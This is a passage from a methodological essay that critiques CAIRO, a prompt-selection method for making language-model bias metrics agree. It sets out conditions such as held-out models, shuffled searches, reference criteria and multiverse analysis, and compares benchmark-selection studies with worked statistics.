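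2. She runs the search on the 20 models, chooses one pair of prompt subsets and publishes the choice.
3. She scores the 40 test models with the selected prompts, the original prompts and all reviewed rewordings.
4. She calculates the three correlations once and reports them whatever they are.
5. She repeats the test on models released after the search.

Splitting models by family tests whether the prompts work on unfamiliar families, but the held-out models may be old, so it may not show whether the prompts still work on newer ones. Splitting by release date tests that, but a new model may closely resemble its predecessors in the same family.

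Suppose that the selected prompts give a correlation of 0.6 on the 40 test models. To find the uncertainty, she converts r to Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The random error in z is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.693 and the standard deviation is 1/√37, or 0.164. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.164, or 0.371 to 1.015, which converts back to correlations of 0.35 to 0.77. With other numbers of models, the same correlation would give:

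| Held-out models | 95% interval around r = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with no relationship at all and with nearly the 0.90 that CAIRO reported.

These intervals assume that the models are unrelated, and similar scores within a family make them wider. As an approximation, if pairs of models within a family correlate at ρ on each metric, n models in families of size m are worth

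n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

unrelated models. For 40 models in ten families of four, with ρ = 0.8, this gives about 14. The interval around 0.6 then widens to between 0.09 and 0.86.

The researcher also needs to compare the held-out correlation with the one the original prompts produce on the same test models. If the original prompts gave 0.30 and the selected prompts gave 0.60, she would need about 110 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two correlations as independent. Somewhat fewer might be enough, since both correlations come from the same models and their errors are probably correlated.

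A gain as large as CAIRO's would be much easier to confirm, so a first useful test of CAIRO would not need a very large panel of models. If the true correlations for gender were 0.30 with the original prompts and 0.90 with the selected ones, a test on 20 unrelated new models would find a significant difference about 92% of the time, and a test on ten would find one about 59% of the time.

### How studies of benchmark selection test their choices

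Researchers face a similar problem when they run a new model on a few benchmarks to predict its scores on the rest, because their choice of benchmarks may suit only the models they used to make it. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tested several selection rules on 11 collections of published scores. Each time, Smola chose the benchmarks using nine tenths of the models and predicted the remaining tenth's scores on the unselected benchmarks. Smola measured success by R², the share of the variation in those scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average.

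In a second test, Smola held out whole families. The table shows the results of choosing five benchmarks with the recommended rule, which looks for a close stand-in for every benchmark:

| Collection | R² on random held-out models | R² on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects of a knowledge test) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MTEB (tasks for text-embedding models) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| HELM Lite (a language-model leaderboard) | 0.72 | 0.38 |
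| MERGED (nine leaderboards combined) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| BenchPress (scores from public reports) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Predictions were usually worse for unfamiliar families, and much worse on HELM Lite. A researcher who split models at random would have missed this.

The BenchPress result is a warning for CAIRO. On that collection, a closely related rule had an expected R² of 0.756, based on correlations among the models used for selection, but its R² on held-out models was −0.085, worse than guessing the average. On MMLU, with 5,452 models, the expected and actual values nearly matched (0.921 and 0.920). BenchPress had only 83 models and was missing two thirds of its scores, so its correlations were unreliable. The number of models also mattered on MERGED. When Smola chose benchmarks using about 12 of its 118 models instead of about 106, R² fell from 0.61 to 0.14, no better than choosing at random.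 CAIRO used ten models, but it had complete scores for them, whereas MERGED has many gaps.

Smola also found that another way of estimating the correlations would have raised the figure from −0.085 to 0.301, but kept the original method to avoid choosing a method after seeing the results.

Researchers who test on later models should calculate the correlation separately among those models. For HELM Lite, Smola chose benchmarks using 30 models from the first release and predicted the scores of 61 later ones with an R² of 0.72. This was partly because scores shifted overall between the two groups. Measured against the later models' own average, R² was only 0.37. Fairness metrics could have the same problem. If newer models produce less toxic text overall, any two toxicity gaps may correlate across a mixture of old and new models.

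Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested their choice of benchmarks less strictly. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. The best five had a median prediction error of 3.93 points. They state that this figure does not estimate the error for new models, because they chose the five on the same data.

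They tested predictions for 27 later models, using only data from models released earlier. With five of a new model's scores known, the median error was 4.83 points. But those five scores were picked at random, so although the test shows that five scores can be informative, it doesn't show that the specific five benchmarks they selected work on later models. The errors also look smaller than they are because known scores count as predictions with zero error. When ten scores are known for a model that has only 21, nearly half the errors are automatically zero.

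Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their chosen benchmarks clearly beat random ones. Smola, using an earlier version of the same collection, found that no selection rule significantly beat random choice. The two studies used different prediction methods and slightly different data, but much of the difference in results is probably because only Smola tested on held-out models.

### Predicting scores and measuring bias

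When researchers choose some benchmarks to predict scores on the rest, they can check the predictions against a held-out model's actual scores, which don't change with the choice of benchmarks. CAIRO lacks this check because it adjusts both metrics, so neither provides a fixed target. A fairer test would select rewordings of HolisticBias only and check whether they predict a model's score on the complete, unselected set of HONEST prompts.

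Even then, good predictions wouldn't show that the prompts measure bias. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, the main pattern behind the scores is general capability, which all 133 benchmarks follow to some degree. If a mathematics test accurately predicted a bias score, someone could skip the bias test to save money, but that wouldn't mean that the mathematics test measures bias or that the bias test had been unnecessary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that running a predictable benchmark can still reveal where a model fails.

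An arbitrary choice also matters more for measuring bias than for prediction. When Smola repeated the selection on different subsamples of MERGED's models, two selections typically shared only about one of their five benchmarks, but this was harmless because they predicted equally well. When measuring bias, the model ranked worst can differ between two equally good selections, as it did in the four-model example.

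Smola also chose benchmarks after withholding all data on one type of task, such as the scores from one leaderboard. On MTEB and MERGED, the chosen benchmarks predicted the withheld scores no better than random ones did. Prompts chosen without regard to a social group may similarly reveal little about how models treat that group. Smola suggests always including some mandatory benchmarks and regularly running the full set, and both precautions would suit fairness metrics.

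The seventh condition is a check against a reference criterion, such as the gap in how often a model selects job applicants from different groups. This guards against metrics that agree on new models because they share a flaw. The researcher should choose the criterion before the search, then calculate how strongly the metrics correlate with it on the held-out models under the selected, original and averaged prompts. If selection raised the agreement between two metrics from 0.3 to 0.6 but lowered their correlation with the criterion from 0.5 to 0.4, it would have made them worse measures of that kind of bias.

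### Which claims need which conditions

A researcher who claims only to have found prompts on which two metrics correlate at 0.90 across ten named models needs to disclose the search. To claim that the metrics have something in common across those models, she also needs the shuffled searches. To claim that they will agree on other models, she needs the held-out test, and she must have fixed the groups beforehand, or it will be unclear what the metrics agree about.

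A researcher who claims that selection made the metrics better measures of gender bias must meet all seven conditions. She could perhaps relax the review of the prompts' content if the reference criterion covers every group and kind of behaviour she cares about, because the criterion would reveal any damage the selection caused, but few criteria are that broad. To claim that one model is less biased than another, she must also show that the two models rank in the same order on the other prompt subsets that score nearly as well as the selected one.

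Zayed and colleagues made claims of several of these kinds, and their study meets none of the conditions in full:

| Condition | CAIRO study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Construct and groups fixed beforehand | Partly met | Uses one toxicity measure throughout, but the groups differ between metrics |
| Exclusion only for content or quality | Fails | Selects prompt versions by their effect on the correlation |
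| Minimum coverage | Partly met | Always keeps the original prompts, but sets no minimum for groups or content |
| Comparison with shuffled searches | Unreported | Compares the best subsets only with the average subset |
| All subsets and rankings published | Mostly unreported | Shows models' scores for the original and selected prompts, but not for the runners-up |
| Held-out models | Fails | Reports the correlation for the same ten models that chose the prompts |
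| Reference criterion | Fails | Has no independent measure of the models' bias |

The shuffled searches and the missing rankings would take little work to add, since they need only scores that the researchers must already have calculated. The held-out test would require new model runs. CAIRO works by selecting prompts for their effect on agreement, so a version that met the second condition would be a different method.

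### Alternatives that need no search for agreement

The simplest alternative is to average over all rewordings that pass a quality review. This would add no model runs to CAIRO's development, because the search needs a score for every version anyway. Later users would have to run 16 versions of each metric instead of, say, the six in a selected subset. An option that needs fewer runs is to draw wordings at random, as *BiasLab* (2026) does for the instructions that surround its questions. Each wording has the same chance of selection, so no model systematically gets a more favourable mix. Averaging removes the temptation to choose, but it may not make the metrics agree, and it did not in the CAIRO study.

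Larger prompt banks reduce random error, but halving it takes about four times as many prompts. Kumar had 362 English items and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.02 between two languages would take about 850 per language. BOLD's religion test would need about 2,500 prompts instead of 639 to match the number per group in HONEST's gender test. Someone would have to find or write the additional prompts, because rewording the existing ones adds no new content. More prompts from the same source also share its peculiarities. In Kumar's audit, most of the apparent drop in bias outside English came from items taken from a single benchmark.

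Researchers can also report each metric separately, which requires no extra computation. Readers then don't get a single ranking, which may be appropriate if no single ranking is well supported. If scores are normally distributed and two metrics have a correlation of 0.30, they would put about 27 of the 45 pairs in a panel of ten models in the same order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Separate reports are easier to interpret if they include what Kumar calls a noise floor, which is how far a score moves when only the wording changes. In Kumar's audit, rewording English moved a model's average score by 0.008, so the drop of 0.007 between English and Spanish was too small to interpret. Separate reporting works only if researchers publish every metric they ran, since otherwise they can choose the most flattering one.

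Multiverse analysis reports the result under every reasonable combination of choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it from psychology to fairness. The analyst lists the decisions behind a result, including those that people usually make without thinking, and calculates the fairness score for every combination of options. She then looks at the distribution of scores and works out which decisions affect the score most.

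Simson and colleagues studied a system that predicts who in the United States has public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and whether to include race, gave 61,440 combinations. They separately varied how to evaluate a finished system. An analyst could compare racial groups individually or as majority and minority, keep or drop small groups, and test on any of seven populations, such as everyone or only people in Los Angeles. These options give 28 ways to evaluate the same system. They found that these evaluation choices can drastically change its fairness score, so a dishonest company could make a discriminatory system look fair without altering it.

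CAIRO already carries out most of a multiverse analysis, but reports only the best correlation and the average. For the four-model example, a multiverse report would give all four correlations, from −0.13 to 0.93, and state that the most biased model was always C or D and the least biased always A or B. Using only CAIRO's chosen pair, one would conclude that C is the most biased and B the least, which is more precise than the data justify.

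The amount of computation depends on what varies. Simson and colleagues' design decisions require training a new system for each combination, while the 28 evaluations can reuse one system's predictions. Large sets of results are also harder to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis in computational social science, needed six charts to show its 960 combinations. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that no single multiverse is the correct one. A faulty rewording widens the range of results without showing anything about bias, so the review of prompt quality matters here too. The grid can also miss decisions that affect the results. *ForkSCOPE* cites a study in which many teams analysed the same question, and the decisions that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation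 in the results.

None of these methods explains why two metrics disagree. To find out, researchers can standardise the metrics and then vary one feature at a time, as Marcuzzi and colleagues did with nine bias benchmarks. The gap they found between forced choices and questions about one option at a time disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer, so the format mattered mainly when models had to guess. Instructions to reason step by step also affected scores. On gender stereotypes from Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B's forced-choice score fell from 0.74 to 0.17 when the prompt asked for an immediate answer instead. A search for agreement could have hidden these effects by keeping only the questions on which the two formats happened to match.

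Standardising takes a lot of work. Marcuzzi and colleagues had to write new questions for benchmarks that existed in only one format. They also prepared 54 versions of the surrounding instructions but could run them only on some models and benchmarks. At their usual 25 replies per prompt, 54 versions require 1,350 replies per question. They left out commercial models because of the cost.

A smaller version of the approach could explain why BOLD and HolisticBias disagree on gender. Researchers would combine each metric's list of groups with each metric's sentence style, making four sets of prompts. Two already exist, and the other two would be HolisticBias's templates about men and women, and encyclopedia-style openings about the groups in HolisticBias's list. If the ranking of models changed with the groups but not with the style, the metrics would be measuring bias against different people,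 and rewording the prompts should not make them agree.
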